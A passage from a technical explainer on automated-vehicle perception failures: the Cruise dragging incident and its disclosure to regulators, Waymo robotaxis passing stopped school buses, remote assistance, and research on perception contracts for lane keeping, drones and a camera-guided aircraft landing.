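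Koopman also identifies a broader perception fault, which he calls the "vanishing pedestrian". The software had tracked a woman for more than half a minute, but after another car hit her a few feet away, it behaved as if she were no longer there. Exponent reports the broken track, but mainly as the reason the software misidentified the point of impact. Koopman argues that the system should have allowed for the possibility that she was still close by. It could have done this without locating her exactly, by including uncertainty in its estimate of her position.

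Exponent and Koopman also judge the car by different standards. Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed, and compares the car's chances of avoiding the first impact with those of a reasonable human. Koopman objects that the report switches between human and machine standards, excusing the late braking because a human could not have reacted in time even though it calculates that a machine could have. He takes the absence of a malfunction to mean that the design was inadequate for the situation. His reading also has a weakness, because he had to assume that the redacted passages would not contradict the visible ones.

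### What regulators were shown

By the morning of 3 October, more than 100 Cruise employees had been told about the dragging. A 45-second video from nine of the car's cameras showed it. Cruise's staff planned to play the video for officials and answer questions, without bringing up the dragging themselves. Quinn Emanuel reconstructed what each audience received.

| Audience | What Cruise provided |
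|---|---|
| Journalists | a video ending at the impact, and a statement that the car had stopped immediately |
| NHTSA | the full video on a failing connection, then a complete copy that afternoon; two written reports that omitted the dragging |
| DMV | the full video with glitches, according to most Cruise attendees; footage ending at the first stop, according to the DMV; a complete copy on 13 October |
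| City transport, police and fire officials | the full video without glitches, after which they asked about the second movement |
| California Public Utilities Commission | a phone call that left out the pullover, then the full video on 19 October |

The fault that led to the recall appeared in the part of the footage that some of these audiences missed. Footage ending at the first stop shows a car braking late for a person thrown in front of it. An investigator who saw only that would have reason to ask about anticipation and braking, but not to examine the rules for pulling over.

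Before its meeting, NHTSA had asked whether the software or a remote assistant could tell that a pedestrian was trapped. According to meeting notes, Cruise's presenter said that both the remote staff and the sensors could. The car had failed to recognise that a person was trapped and had pulled over, but nobody mentioned the pullover, so officials could have concluded that the car had recognised the trapped person and stayed still.

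Even the complete video shows the car's actions and surroundings but not its internal estimates. When DMV officials asked on 16 October why the car had moved, Cruise replied that the collision had triggered a pullover. It did not explain that the car had mistaken the collision for a side impact, which it later disclosed in the recall filing. Regulators needed either the car's internal data or an accurate account of it from Cruise to separate the perception error from the decision error.

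The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the omission had made it harder for the agency to evaluate the cars' safety. The law firm Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and mistakes in judgment, and found that the evidence so far did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm represented both Cruise and GM, and that its report left out GM's internal discussions. Claims Journal (2024) reported in November that Cruise had admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and would pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

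In October 2023, NHTSA opened a wider investigation into whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians. It closed the investigation in January 2025, citing the recall and the fact that Cruise no longer had any automated cars on public roads. The agency identified five collisions with pedestrians and noted that the car took avoiding action in each, but its closing summary contains no finding on whether the software should have reacted sooner.

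## Waymo robotaxis and stopped school buses, 2025 to 2026

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop arm, a small stop sign on its left side. Every US state requires drivers to stop for these signals. During 2025 and 2026, driverless taxis from Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary, repeatedly drove past buses that were showing them. Waymo reported no collisions. It diagnosed a fault, repaired it and filed a recall, but more incidents followed, so it is unclear whether the diagnosis was right.

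### From Atlanta to the recall

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, steered briefly right to clear the bus's front corner, turned left across its front and drove away along its left side. It passed near children getting off, then passed the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE25013, on 17 October. The agency knew of only this incident, from a media report, but thought earlier ones were likely because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

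Waymo first described the Atlanta incident as a perception problem. According to *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*, the company said the bus was partly blocking the driveway and the car could not see the flashing lights or the stop sign. That could explain why the car set off, since the stop arm was on the far side of the bus, but it explains less well why the car kept going after it rounded the front. Waymo said it had updated its software.

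More evidence came from Austin, Texas, where the school district had fitted cameras to all 519 of its buses in 2024. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated 20 November, counts 19 incidents since the school year began. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* describes two patterns in the footage. Some cars drove past the first stop arm and halted abruptly beside the bus, before reaching the second. Others stopped, then drove around the bus a few seconds later. The first pattern suggests that the software recognised the bus or its signals late. In the second, the cars responded to the bus but did not keep waiting for it.

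The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were being picked up and dropped off. Topka, head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025) whether it would do so, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall. Waymo announced the recall on 5 December. The company considered its recent software fixes sufficient and would not suspend service, Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

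### What the recall changed

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 vehicles and attributes the fault to two parts of the software acting together. Features that kept cars out of the way of "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses, had been present for some time without causing the problem. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, added a new method of predicting what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way.

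That conclusion was presumably false, since a bus that is loading children is not trying to leave. It was a perception error in the broad sense, which includes wrong forecasts. Driving on was also a decision error, because the law required the car to wait even if it was in the bus's way. Both perception and decision-making were at fault under the substitution test. Restoring the old prediction method would have prevented the behaviour, if Waymo's account is right, and so would a rule that put waiting first.

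Waymo changed the rule so that the software no longer ranks clearing the way above staying still for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo did not mention a change to the prediction method in its recall report, though the same release contained other, unspecified "enhancements" to behaviour around school buses. As in the Cruise recall, the company made the response safer but may have left the false estimate in place.

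The new rule works only if the software recognises the school bus and its signals in time. According to the recall, the defect affected vehicles that were "stopped or stopping" and then moved off again. This matches the second pattern in the Austin footage but does not clearly match the first, in which the cars stopped only after passing a stop arm.

Waymo linked the defect to 12 citations dated between 25 September and 14 November. The Austin district alone had counted 19 incidents by 20 November. The two figures are not directly comparable because an incident does not necessarily lead to a citation, but the gap could reflect a second cause.

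### The incident of 12 January 2026

The NTSB, which opened its own investigation in January, gives the clearest account of an incident after the repair. Its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), reaches no conclusion about the cause.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, in daylight and clear, dry weather, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, a service in which people answer questions from the cars. A fourth car passed the bus before an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then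 drove on past the extended stop arms, and the car behind it followed.

The agent's answer was wrong, but nobody has established why. The agent may have misjudged a clear view, which would be the agent's error. Or the lights and arms may have been hard to make out in the images the agent received. The wording of the prompt may also have caused confusion, because "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. Those last two problems would lie partly in the equipment and interface Waymo provided. To tell which explanation is right, investigators need the images the agent received, not just the footage from the bus.

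It is also unclear what the car's software had estimated. The prompt suggests low confidence about the bus or its signals, but Waymo might require a human to confirm the software's estimate even when its confidence is high. Low confidence in clear daylight, with the signals on, would be a weakness in perception. Stopping to check with a human was still a sound response, and an example of probing.

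The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the evidence. The NTSB has determined that a person gave a wrong answer and the car then moved, but it has not determined that human error was the probable cause and has yet to explain why the answer was enough to make the car move.

### Remote assistance as part of perception

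Waymo's remote agents respond to requests rather than monitoring its cars continuously, according to a letter from the company published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). They usually respond within seconds with "a piece of data or advice", and the driving system decides whether to use it. The Uber operator in Tempe, by contrast, had to watch the road and notice hazards unprompted. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that about 70 Waymo agents are on duty at any time, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines.

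An agent who tells a car whether a bus has its signals on is therefore doing perception. In the control loop notation, the agent's answer is an input to the estimate y, along with the camera and lidar data. If the software took "No" as true, the system as a whole made a perception error on 12 January, and driving on was consistent with the resulting estimate.

But a system that can reject advice also has to decide how much to trust it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software put the probability that the signals were on at 90 percent, and that agents answer such questions wrongly 1 percent of the time. The odds that the signals are on start at 9 to 1. A "No" is 99 times more likely if they are off than if they are on, so the odds fall to 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8 percent. If the car then drives on, that is the chance that it will pass children boarding a bus.

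As in the Cruise calculation, if wrongly passing the bus is a thousand times worse than waiting needlessly, the probability that passing is wrong has to fall below about 0.1 percent before the car moves. One answer from an agent this reliable can't bring it that low. A second "No" from another agent would lower it to about 0.09 percent, but only if the two agents' mistakes were independent, which they would not be if both were looking at the same poor image. Waiting for the bus to move would settle the question with a short delay.

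On these assumptions, letting one answer end the wait was a decision error. But if the software had already estimated a very low probability that the signals were on, a "No" could reasonably have been enough. The NTSB has not published the software's estimate or the rule for combining it with the reply.

Senator Ed Markey took up the same weakness in February 2026, when he wrote to seven companies that operate automated vehicles about their remote staff. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) reports that every company claimed its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and cites the Austin incident as a reason to doubt this. The doubt is fair, because this safeguard is weakest in the situations where cars use remote assistance most. A car can reject advice that conflicts with what it has already detected, but it asks for help mainly when it can't interpret the scene on its own.

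Markey's report raises two other possible explanations, a slow connection and an agent without a US driving licence, but neither fits the incident well. Waymo reported an average one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States, and the stop arms were still out when the car drove past. Waymo requires a US licence of all but some overseas workers, and this agent was in Michigan.

The report's most useful finding for an investigator is that no company would disclose how often its vehicles request help. Without that number, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the bad answer on 12 January was a rare error or part of a common problem. Markey has asked federal safety officials to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

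### Incidents after the repair

A repair to a fleet works like a substitution test on public roads, but a poor one, because traffic, routes and the rest of the software change at the same time. If failures continue after the repair, the original diagnosis may be wrong, but there are several other possible explanations.

| Explanation for a later incident | What the car's records would show |
|---|---|
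| the diagnosis was wrong | no sign, even in the earlier incidents, that the car thought it was blocking a bus |
| the diagnosis was right but the repair was incomplete | the car again moved off to clear the way |
| there was a second fault | the software missed the signals or recognised them late |
| a remote agent gave a wrong answer | a prompt and a reply just before the car moved |
| the car had not yet received the repair | an older software version |
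| the update introduced a new fault | behaviour that no earlier version produced |

The 12 January incident belongs in the fourth row, and perhaps also the third. It provides little evidence about Waymo's original diagnosis, because the repaired rule applies to a bus with active signals and the agent had just told the car there were none. But it shows that fixing the rule was not enough to keep the cars behind stopped buses.

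Some of the first reported failures of the repair may belong in the fifth row. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the Austin district counted five incidents in November after Waymo's software updates. But Waymo installed the repair in stages between 5 and 17 November, so some of those cars may still have had the old version. That can't explain the incidents after 17 November. The district's police chief, quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*, took an incident on 1 December as evidence that the changes had not fixed the problem. Slashdot's *Waymo is Having a Hard Time Stopping For School Buses* summarises a count of at least 24 violations in Austin, including one on 19 January in which a car drove past a bus while children waited to cross.

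There are also signs of a second fault in perception. Waymo told Fox 7 Austin (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*) that it had worked with the district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions". Such data would help a system recognise the signals, but correcting a rule about giving way would not require it. Collecting the data doesn't prove that the cars had trouble seeing the lights, since Waymo may have been checking whether they did or making a general improvement.

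In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman counts two failed fixes and asks how anyone can trust the next claim that the problem is solved. He also asks whether the behaviour was new. If it was old, Waymo either didn't know about it or didn't act. If it began in autumn 2025, the company's testing missed it, and the safe miles driven on earlier software were not evidence that the new version was safe. Waymo's recall report supports the view that the fault it describes was new, but doesn't explain how the August release passed its tests.

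Koopman suggests that rules which apply only around school buses are hard for a system trained end to end, because a stop sign on a bus means something different from one on a post. He offers this as a topic for the industry, not as a finding about Waymo. His criticism of the company's refusal to pause operations doesn't depend on the cause, because keeping cars away from school buses at certain hours would have reduced the risk whichever component was at fault and given engineers time to identify it.

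Waymo says its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week and do so better than human drivers. Koopman roughly estimates that they commit perhaps ten times as many violations as people do. The Austin district mailed more than 6,700 citations between August and late 2025, nearly all to human drivers, but that total can't settle the dispute unless we also know how many buses each group met. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), dated 3 December, NHTSA asked Waymo for its number of encounters. It also asked for the software version in each incident, any contact with remote assistance, the car's planned path and the predicted paths of others, and views of the perception and planning behind the car's decisions. With those records, the agency could sort the incidents into the rows above.

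On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the filing, where the agency says "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo reported the fix complete. The totals are confidential. In Austin, most of the incidents known by January had happened before that date, so NHTSA's majority probably includes incidents that are not public.

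The fix could have worked even if most of the incidents came after it, because the later period was longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the repair was complete, and roughly 35 school weeks passed between then and the opening of the query. If 60 percent of the incidents fell in the later period, the weekly rate would have dropped by about 60 percent. But Bot Mutiny reports that Waymo says it has received no citations since March. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) does not mention this. If the incidents also stopped in March, the later ones all happened within about 12 school weeks of the repair, and the same 60 percent would mean that the rate did not fall until some further change took effect.

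A lack of citations is weaker evidence than a lack of incidents, particularly in cities whose buses have no cameras. If the incidents did stop in March, the software changes made around then would be a better guide to the remaining fault than the November repair. In its statement, Waymo credits "significant improvements to vehicle behavior around school buses" but does not specify them.

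## Perception contracts and a camera-guided aircraft landing

In the robotaxi cases, investigators could compare the software's estimates with what was on the road, but they had no published limit on how wrong an estimate could be before perception was at fault. Without such a limit, as the braking example showed, there may be no definite answer to which component failed. A perception contract sets this limit. Researchers, many of them at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, have built contracts for cars, drones and a simulated aircraft that lands by camera, and have used them to work out in advance when each system is safe.

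### The missing specification

Engineers usually test a component against a specification, which states what it should output for each input. A neural network that estimates position from camera images has no usable specification. Requiring the exact position would be too strict, because every network is slightly off, and nobody can write down which images correspond to which position in every kind of light. The behavior of the whole system is much easier to specify, for example by requiring that a car stay in its lane regardless of what the camera images look like.

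In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021), Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues derived a requirement for perception from a requirement of this kind. They simulated an electric car steering along a straight road. A network called LaneNet finds the lane markings in each image, and other software uses them to estimate the car's distance from the lane centre and its angle to the lane. A steering rule computes the steering angle from these two estimates.

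Hsieh and colleagues divided the car's possible positions and headings into a grid. For each cell, they collected at least 300 images, compared LaneNet's estimates with the true values, and fitted a linear formula for the typical estimate. They then used the steering rule and the car's equations of motion to calculate how far an estimate could stray from the typical value before the car broke a safety condition. This gave them a set of harmless estimates for each cell, and they counted how often LaneNet's output fell inside it.

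With the finest grid, more than 90 percent of estimates fell inside the set in several cells, but the share was very low in others. Hsieh and colleagues trace many of the low scores to the safety condition rather than to LaneNet. The condition required that the car's tracking error never grow from one step to the next. Suppose the car is 1 cm left of centre and the software places it 1 cm to the right. The car steers left, and its error grows. The condition therefore required almost perfect perception near the centre, where mistakes matter least. The same pattern appeared in their second case, a farm robot that drives between rows of crops.

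Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues avoid the problem in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (2023) by applying the condition only when the car is some way from the centre. An engineer who retrained LaneNet because of the low scores would have been fixing the wrong part.

### The definition

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define a contract as a map M from each true state x to a set M(x) of allowed estimates. It has to meet two conditions:

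- *Conformance*: for every state and environment the contract covers, the real estimate h(x, e) lies in M(x).
- *Correctness*: the system meets its safety requirement even if perception returns the worst estimate in M(x) at every step.

A larger M(x) makes conformance easier and correctness harder. If M(x) contains every possible estimate, perception always conforms, but the controller gets no information from it. If M(x) contains only the true value, a good controller is safe, but no real network conforms.

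The size of the set can vary with the state. Astorga and colleagues point out that a car aligned with the road in the middle of its lane can tolerate a larger error than one at the edge. For lane keeping, their software learned contracts that are small decision trees comparing true and estimated values. The researchers doubt that people could write such contracts by hand, because a trained network makes different errors in different regions.

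M(x) doesn't have to contain the true value, x. If a camera always reads 2 to 4 m too long, the allowed estimates might run from x + 2 to x + 4, and the controller might be safe with all of them. A repaired camera that returned exactly x would then break the contract. This happens in the braking example, where a car crashes after someone repairs its sensor.

If both conditions hold, the real system meets its safety requirement. Li and colleagues add the proviso that the contract must cover every state the real system can reach. This proviso isn't circular, even though the purpose of the contract is to find out where the system can go, because the contract can cover a much larger region than necessary, such as all the airspace near a runway, and still support a precise conclusion about the aircraft's path.

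The proof works one step at a time. Let S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on be the sets of states the system could be in at each step if perception could return any estimate the contract allows. The aircraft starts in S₀. Suppose it is in Sₜ at step t. The contract covers its state x, so its estimate lies in M(x), and the next state, f(x, g(h(x, e))), is in Sₜ₊₁. The aircraft is therefore in Sₜ at every step t. Correctness means that all these sets lie inside the safe region, so the aircraft stays there too. The argument uses conformance only at states in these sets, so a contract that covers the whole safe region is enough, and the aircraft's real path doesn't have to be known beforehand.

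### Learning a contract from data

Software can check correctness mathematically from the controller and the vehicle's motion. Conformance is harder to check because it depends on how a network responds to real images. In *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues expect full formal verification of perception models to remain difficult for the foreseeable future. Researchers therefore estimate conformance from samples, as the share of observations for which perception stays inside the contract.

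Li and colleagues' algorithm LearnContract takes a region of states, a range of environments and a target share, such as 90 percent. It draws random pairs of state and environment, runs the perception software on each, and uses regression to fit a formula for the typical estimate in each state, which is the centre of M(x). It then fits a second formula, for the radius, by quantile regression on the estimates' distances from the centre.

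Quantile regression fits a curve with a chosen share of the data below it, whereas ordinary regression fits one through the middle of the data. For a share of 91 percent, it minimizes a loss that adds 0.91 for each unit by which a point lies above the curve and 0.09 for each unit by which a point lies below. Raising the curve slightly lowers the loss by 0.91 per unit for every point above and raises it by 0.09 per unit for every point below. These changes cancel when 9 percent of the points are above the curve and 91 percent are below.

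The share in the sample, p̂, may be higher than the true share, p. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the difference. For n independent samples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

The algorithm needs n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²) samples to keep the gap below ε. In the landing study, Li and colleagues allowed a gap of 1 percent (ε = 0.01) and a 0.1 percent risk of exceeding it (δ = 0.001). That gives ln(1000) / (2 × 0.01²), or about 34,500 samples, which they rounded up to 40,000. They also aimed for 91 percent in the sample so that the true share would be at least 90 percent. Halving the gap would take four times as many samples, but cutting the risk to a tenth would take only a third more.

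Strictly, the inequality applies only to a contract fixed before the samples are drawn, but LearnContract fits the contract to the same samples it uses to measure the share. Measuring the share on fresh data would remove this objection.

A contract that conforms well may still fail the correctness condition. A second algorithm, DaRePC (from "data and requirement guided perception contract"), searches for starting states and environments in which a contract passes. It begins with the full range of both, learns a contract, and computes slightly enlarged versions of the sets Sₜ. Its next step depends on where these enlarged sets lie.

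1. If they stay inside the safe region throughout, it accepts those starting states.
2. If at some step they lie entirely outside the safe region, it returns the starting states and environments as a counterexample, a case in which the system fails.
3. If they lie partly outside, it splits the starting states in two, removes some of the environments, learns a new contract for those that remain, and tries again.

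When DaRePC removes environments, it drops those in which the estimates are far from the truth and narrows the range towards a nominal environment, in which the system is known to work from at least one starting state. Li and colleagues prove that the search always ends, assuming that the system is safe or unsafe by some margin and that the set of estimates the contract allows shrinks around the real estimate as the range of environments narrows. They checked the second assumption on 80,000 samples, and the allowed sets did shrink this way over six rounds of narrowing.

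### The landing study

Li and colleagues tested the method on a simulated aircraft that lands using a camera. Landing by camera could be useful at airports without expensive radio landing systems. The aircraft descends at 10 m/s along a 3-degree slope, starting 120 m above the ground and about 2.3 km from touchdown. A neural network finds key points on the runway in each camera image, and a geometric calculation gives the aircraft's position and orientation from where those points appear. To be safe, the aircraft must stay within a series of boxes that shrink as it approaches the runway. If it leaves them, it must abandon the landing.

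The environment had two variables, the brightness of the ambient light (0.2 to 1.2, with 1.0 as normal) and the sun's angle to the runway (about −6 to 34 degrees). Li and colleagues also studied a simulated drone flying through a series of gates in fog and changing light. The drone estimates its position with a particle filter, which tracks many possible positions and gives more weight to those that fit the latest image.

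| | Aircraft landing | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Target conformance | 90% | 70% |
| Rounds of refinement | 12 | 23 |
| Conformance in the samples used to learn the contract | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Conformance in simulated flights | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Safe flights inside the certified conditions | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Unsafe flights outside them | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The contracts separated safe from unsafe conditions well, but two aircraft landed safely outside the certified range, so that range excluded some safe conditions.

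DaRePC excluded from that range many conditions with brightness below 0.6 or above 1.15. Unexpectedly, it also excluded a patch of nearly normal brightness with the sun at about 14 to 23 degrees. Li and colleagues found that glare in these conditions made the runway too bright for the network to detect its key points. At the same sun angles in dim ambient light (0.4 to 0.6), the sun made up for the lack of light and perception worked reliably. Testing brightness and sun angle separately could have missed both effects. An engineer can also tell from this result that the network is the part to repair, since the geometric calculation can't recover a position from key points that the network never found.

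The result was different for a second set of starting states, in which the aircraft began between 100 and 140 m above the ground instead of between 118 and 122 m. DaRePC split the starting states five times and narrowed the environments towards normal conditions eight times, then returned a counterexample from which all 30 simulated landings failed. Bad light is a less likely explanation for a failure that persists after that much narrowing. The controller may be unable to bring the aircraft back to the path in time, or the boxes may be too small for such a start. Repeating those landings with the true position supplied to the controller would show whether perception contributed.

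Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, extended the method from safety to stability. Their contract guarantees that the aircraft's deviation from the approach path keeps shrinking until it is below 3.6 m. They found contracts for the simulated runway and for Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports with artificial changes in light and snow.

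### How far the guarantee reaches

The proof requires every estimate to lie inside the contract, but Li and colleagues aimed for only 90 percent. In the 30 safe landings, 29,590 of about 30,000 estimates were inside. About 410 were outside, or 14 of the 1,000 estimates in a typical landing, so the proof does not strictly cover a typical flight. One of the 30 aircraft left the computed sets of reachable states, although it stayed inside the safe boxes.

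Closing this gap would be difficult. For a 99 percent chance that every estimate in a landing falls within the contract, no more than about one estimate in 100,000 could fall outside it, assuming that such errors occur independently. To establish that rate with a 0.1 percent risk of being wrong, engineers would have to test about 690,000 estimates and find none outside the contract. They could reach that result by enlarging the contract, but a larger contract might no longer be correct. Li and colleagues faced this conflict with the drone and lowered its target to 70 percent because its perception was sensitive.

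The simulated landings alone can't fill the gap, because 30 safe landings out of 30 are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 10 percent. The contract gives a reason to expect a lower rate. The computed sets allow for the worst permitted estimate at every step, which real perception rarely produces, so there is usually room for a few estimates that are worse than the contract permits.

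That reasoning is weaker if the bad estimates cluster. Fourteen errors scattered over an approach may have no effect, while 14 in a row just before touchdown could push the aircraft off the runway. A conformance rate doesn't distinguish between these cases. Average accuracy scores for object detectors have the same weakness.

The rate also depends on how researchers choose the samples. For both the aircraft and the drone, it was higher in simulated flights than in the samples used to learn the contract, but other flights could just as well produce a lower rate. Hsieh and colleagues similarly warned that, in lane keeping, the share of estimates inside the contract is not the probability that the car is safe unless the test samples match the situations the car will meet.

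### Conditions nobody listed

The landing contract covers changes in brightness and sun angle. Miao and colleagues, whose cruise-control system also relies on a contract, assume that experts will identify the most important environmental factors. If the experts leave one out, such as a dirty lens or repainted runway markings, perception may violate the contract in conditions thought to be certified. Testing more brightness levels and sun angles would not reveal the problem.

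Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, note that earlier contract methods give no guarantee when visual conditions differ from those used to build the model. In their method, they first record how often perception returns each estimate in each state and turn these frequencies into ranges of probabilities. They then compute the lowest chance of success consistent with those ranges. Finally, they collect data in the new environment and calculate the probability that perception there still falls within the ranges. The resulting guarantee consists of the probability that the model still applies and the minimum chance of success if it does.

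In one simulated task, a vehicle had to reach a target whose position it could only estimate. Under the original conditions, the calculated probability that the model still applied was between 65 and 78 percent, and the vehicle succeeded every time. When Peper and colleagues added a large bias to the estimates, the success rate fell to about 50 percent or less and the calculated probability fell to zero.

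The check therefore detects large changes. Peper and colleagues left environments with smaller changes out of the comparison because they could not establish whether these were really outside the model. Small changes are also the ones an operator is least likely to notice. The score was the median fit over all states, so perception could fit badly in nearly half of them without lowering it. Their formal guarantee covers a more cautious version, which uses the state with the worst fit. The check also compares estimates with true states, so someone has to measure the true states in the new environment.

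One way to avoid relying on samples is to model the images themselves. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) describes mathematically how an image changes as the system moves, including uncertain geometric distortions, and uses that description to bound the images the controller may receive and the states it may reach. This gives a proof instead of an estimated rate, but the proof covers only the kinds of image change in the model.

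### Using a contract at run time

A contract maps true states to allowed estimates, but a moving vehicle has only the estimate. It needs the reverse map, the *preimage* of the contract:

M⁻¹(y) = all states x for which y is in M(x).

If perception conforms, the true state is always in this set. In the braking example, with an allowance of 4 m either way, a reading of 48 m has a preimage of 44 to 52 m. A cautious controller would act as if the gap were 44 m.

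Miao and colleagues' cruise-control module makes this kind of worst-case choice by ranking the states in the preimage with a risk function. The ranking must ensure that any action that keeps a riskier state safe also keeps a less risky one safe. They prove that the corrected system stays safe if the risk function meets this condition and conformance is full. The condition is natural for braking, because braking hard enough for a gap of 44 m is also hard enough for 52 m. It is less natural for steering, because if the car might be on either side of the lane centre, a sharp turn that helps in one case could make the other worse. Miao and colleagues chose the weights in their risk function by trial.

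Their experiment began with a substitution test in 54 scenarios, which combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. The car was safe in all 54 with true values in place of the estimates, but only in the nine with clear skies when it used the real perception software. Perception errors therefore caused the failures in the other 45 scenarios, and the correction module made 33 of those safe.

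They attribute the other 12 to the computed preimage sometimes missing the true state. This is plausible, since the preimage also missed the true state for 8.8 percent of their separate test data. But the failures were not spread evenly across the controllers, which used different steering rules.

| Steering rule | Unsafe without correction | Safe with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit (steers towards a point ahead) | 15 | 6 |
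| Stanley (corrects the distance and angle to the lane) | 15 | 12 |
| simplified kinematic | 15 | 15 |

All three controllers used the same perception networks and correction module, on the same roads and in the same weather. The third was safe every time. Either it tolerated errors that the others did not, or it kept the car in positions where the estimates were better. The proof did not apply to the 12 failures because conformance did not hold, but a different steering rule might also have prevented them.

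Miao and colleagues define the preimage in terms of a contract, but compute it with a neural network trained to map a reading directly to a range of possible states. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, call such a map an inverse perception contract. An inverse contract runs on the vehicle and needs only pairs of estimates and true values for training, while an ordinary contract lets engineers check the whole system before the vehicle moves.

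The two can also differ on rare states. A preimage computed from a contract includes every state that fits the reading, however unusual, while a network that learns the reverse map from data tends to favour states that were common in training. If the training drives seldom included a stopped car close ahead in fog, the learned range may leave out that state, even though it is the most important one to include.

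Sun and colleagues tested their inverse contract on a real four-rotor drone. The drone used a camera to find a landing pad and had to switch off its motors within a box 10 cm wide and 5 cm high on the pad. For each camera reading, the inverse contract gave an ellipsoid that should contain the pad. If the ellipsoid fit in the box, the drone landed. If not, it moved closer and measured again, which is a form of probing. It landed safely in all 10 trials, while a version that treated every reading as correct failed in nine of 10.

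Most of the perception error in this experiment came from timing rather than from failures to recognize the pad. The camera and the system that tracked the drone's position were not synchronized, so the software combined an old image with a newer position. When Sun and colleagues enlarged the camera's image buffer, which increased the delay, the share of readings for which the pad lay outside the ellipsoid rose from 0.19 to 11.05 percent. An expert listing environmental factors would probably think of light and weather before a buffer setting. The fault would count as a perception error, but fixing it would require aligning the clocks rather than improving the vision software.

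The more recent *VISION-SLS* (2026) describes a method that learns a bound on perception error, then plans a path and a controller together to account for that error. In a standard test problem where perception is better in some places than others, the planned path goes through the area with smaller errors. A certainty-equivalent controller ignores the difference and has a less certain position estimate as a result. On a task with a small race car, the method was safe in every run, compared with 93 percent of runs for an earlier method. The method's guarantee depends on the learned bound being valid.

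### Assigning blame with a contract

Astorga and colleagues describe a contract as a way to divide the work of showing that a system is safe. Perception's estimates have to stay within the contract, and the rest of the system has to be safe with any estimate the contract allows. After an accident, an investigator can check each obligation separately.

| What the records show | Where to look for the fault |
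|---|---|
| the starting state or conditions were outside the certified range | the decision to operate there |
| conditions were in range, and some estimates were outside the contract | perception |
| conditions were in range, and every estimate was inside the contract | the controller as built, or the model of the vehicle used in the proof |

The third row follows from the proof, which rules out failure when every estimate is allowed and the vehicle moves as the model predicts. If a failure occurs even though every estimate was allowed, something other than perception must have gone wrong, such as a gust of wind that the model left out or a mistake in the controller's code.

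The second row needs more care, because about 410 estimates in the landing study fell outside the contract without causing a failure. An investigator can run a milder substitution test by replacing each estimate outside the contract with the nearest one inside it. Substituting the true value would hold perception to a higher standard than the contract does. If the contract is correct and the model of the vehicle is accurate, replacing every out-of-contract estimate will prevent the failure, so the investigator learns more by replacing a few at a time to find out which ones mattered.

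Checking estimates against a contract can also reveal faults before an accident. Astorga and colleagues argue that engineers learn more from this than from checking whether the vehicle stayed safe. A car on a dry road may stay in its lane despite an estimate that would send it out of the lane at a higher speed or in the wet. That estimate would violate a contract that covers those conditions, even though the car stayed safe.

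Both uses require a record of the true state. Simulators record it automatically, and Sun and colleagues used a motion-capture system in their laboratory. On a public road or at an ordinary airport, an investigator would need a second, more accurate sensor that does not fail in the same conditions.

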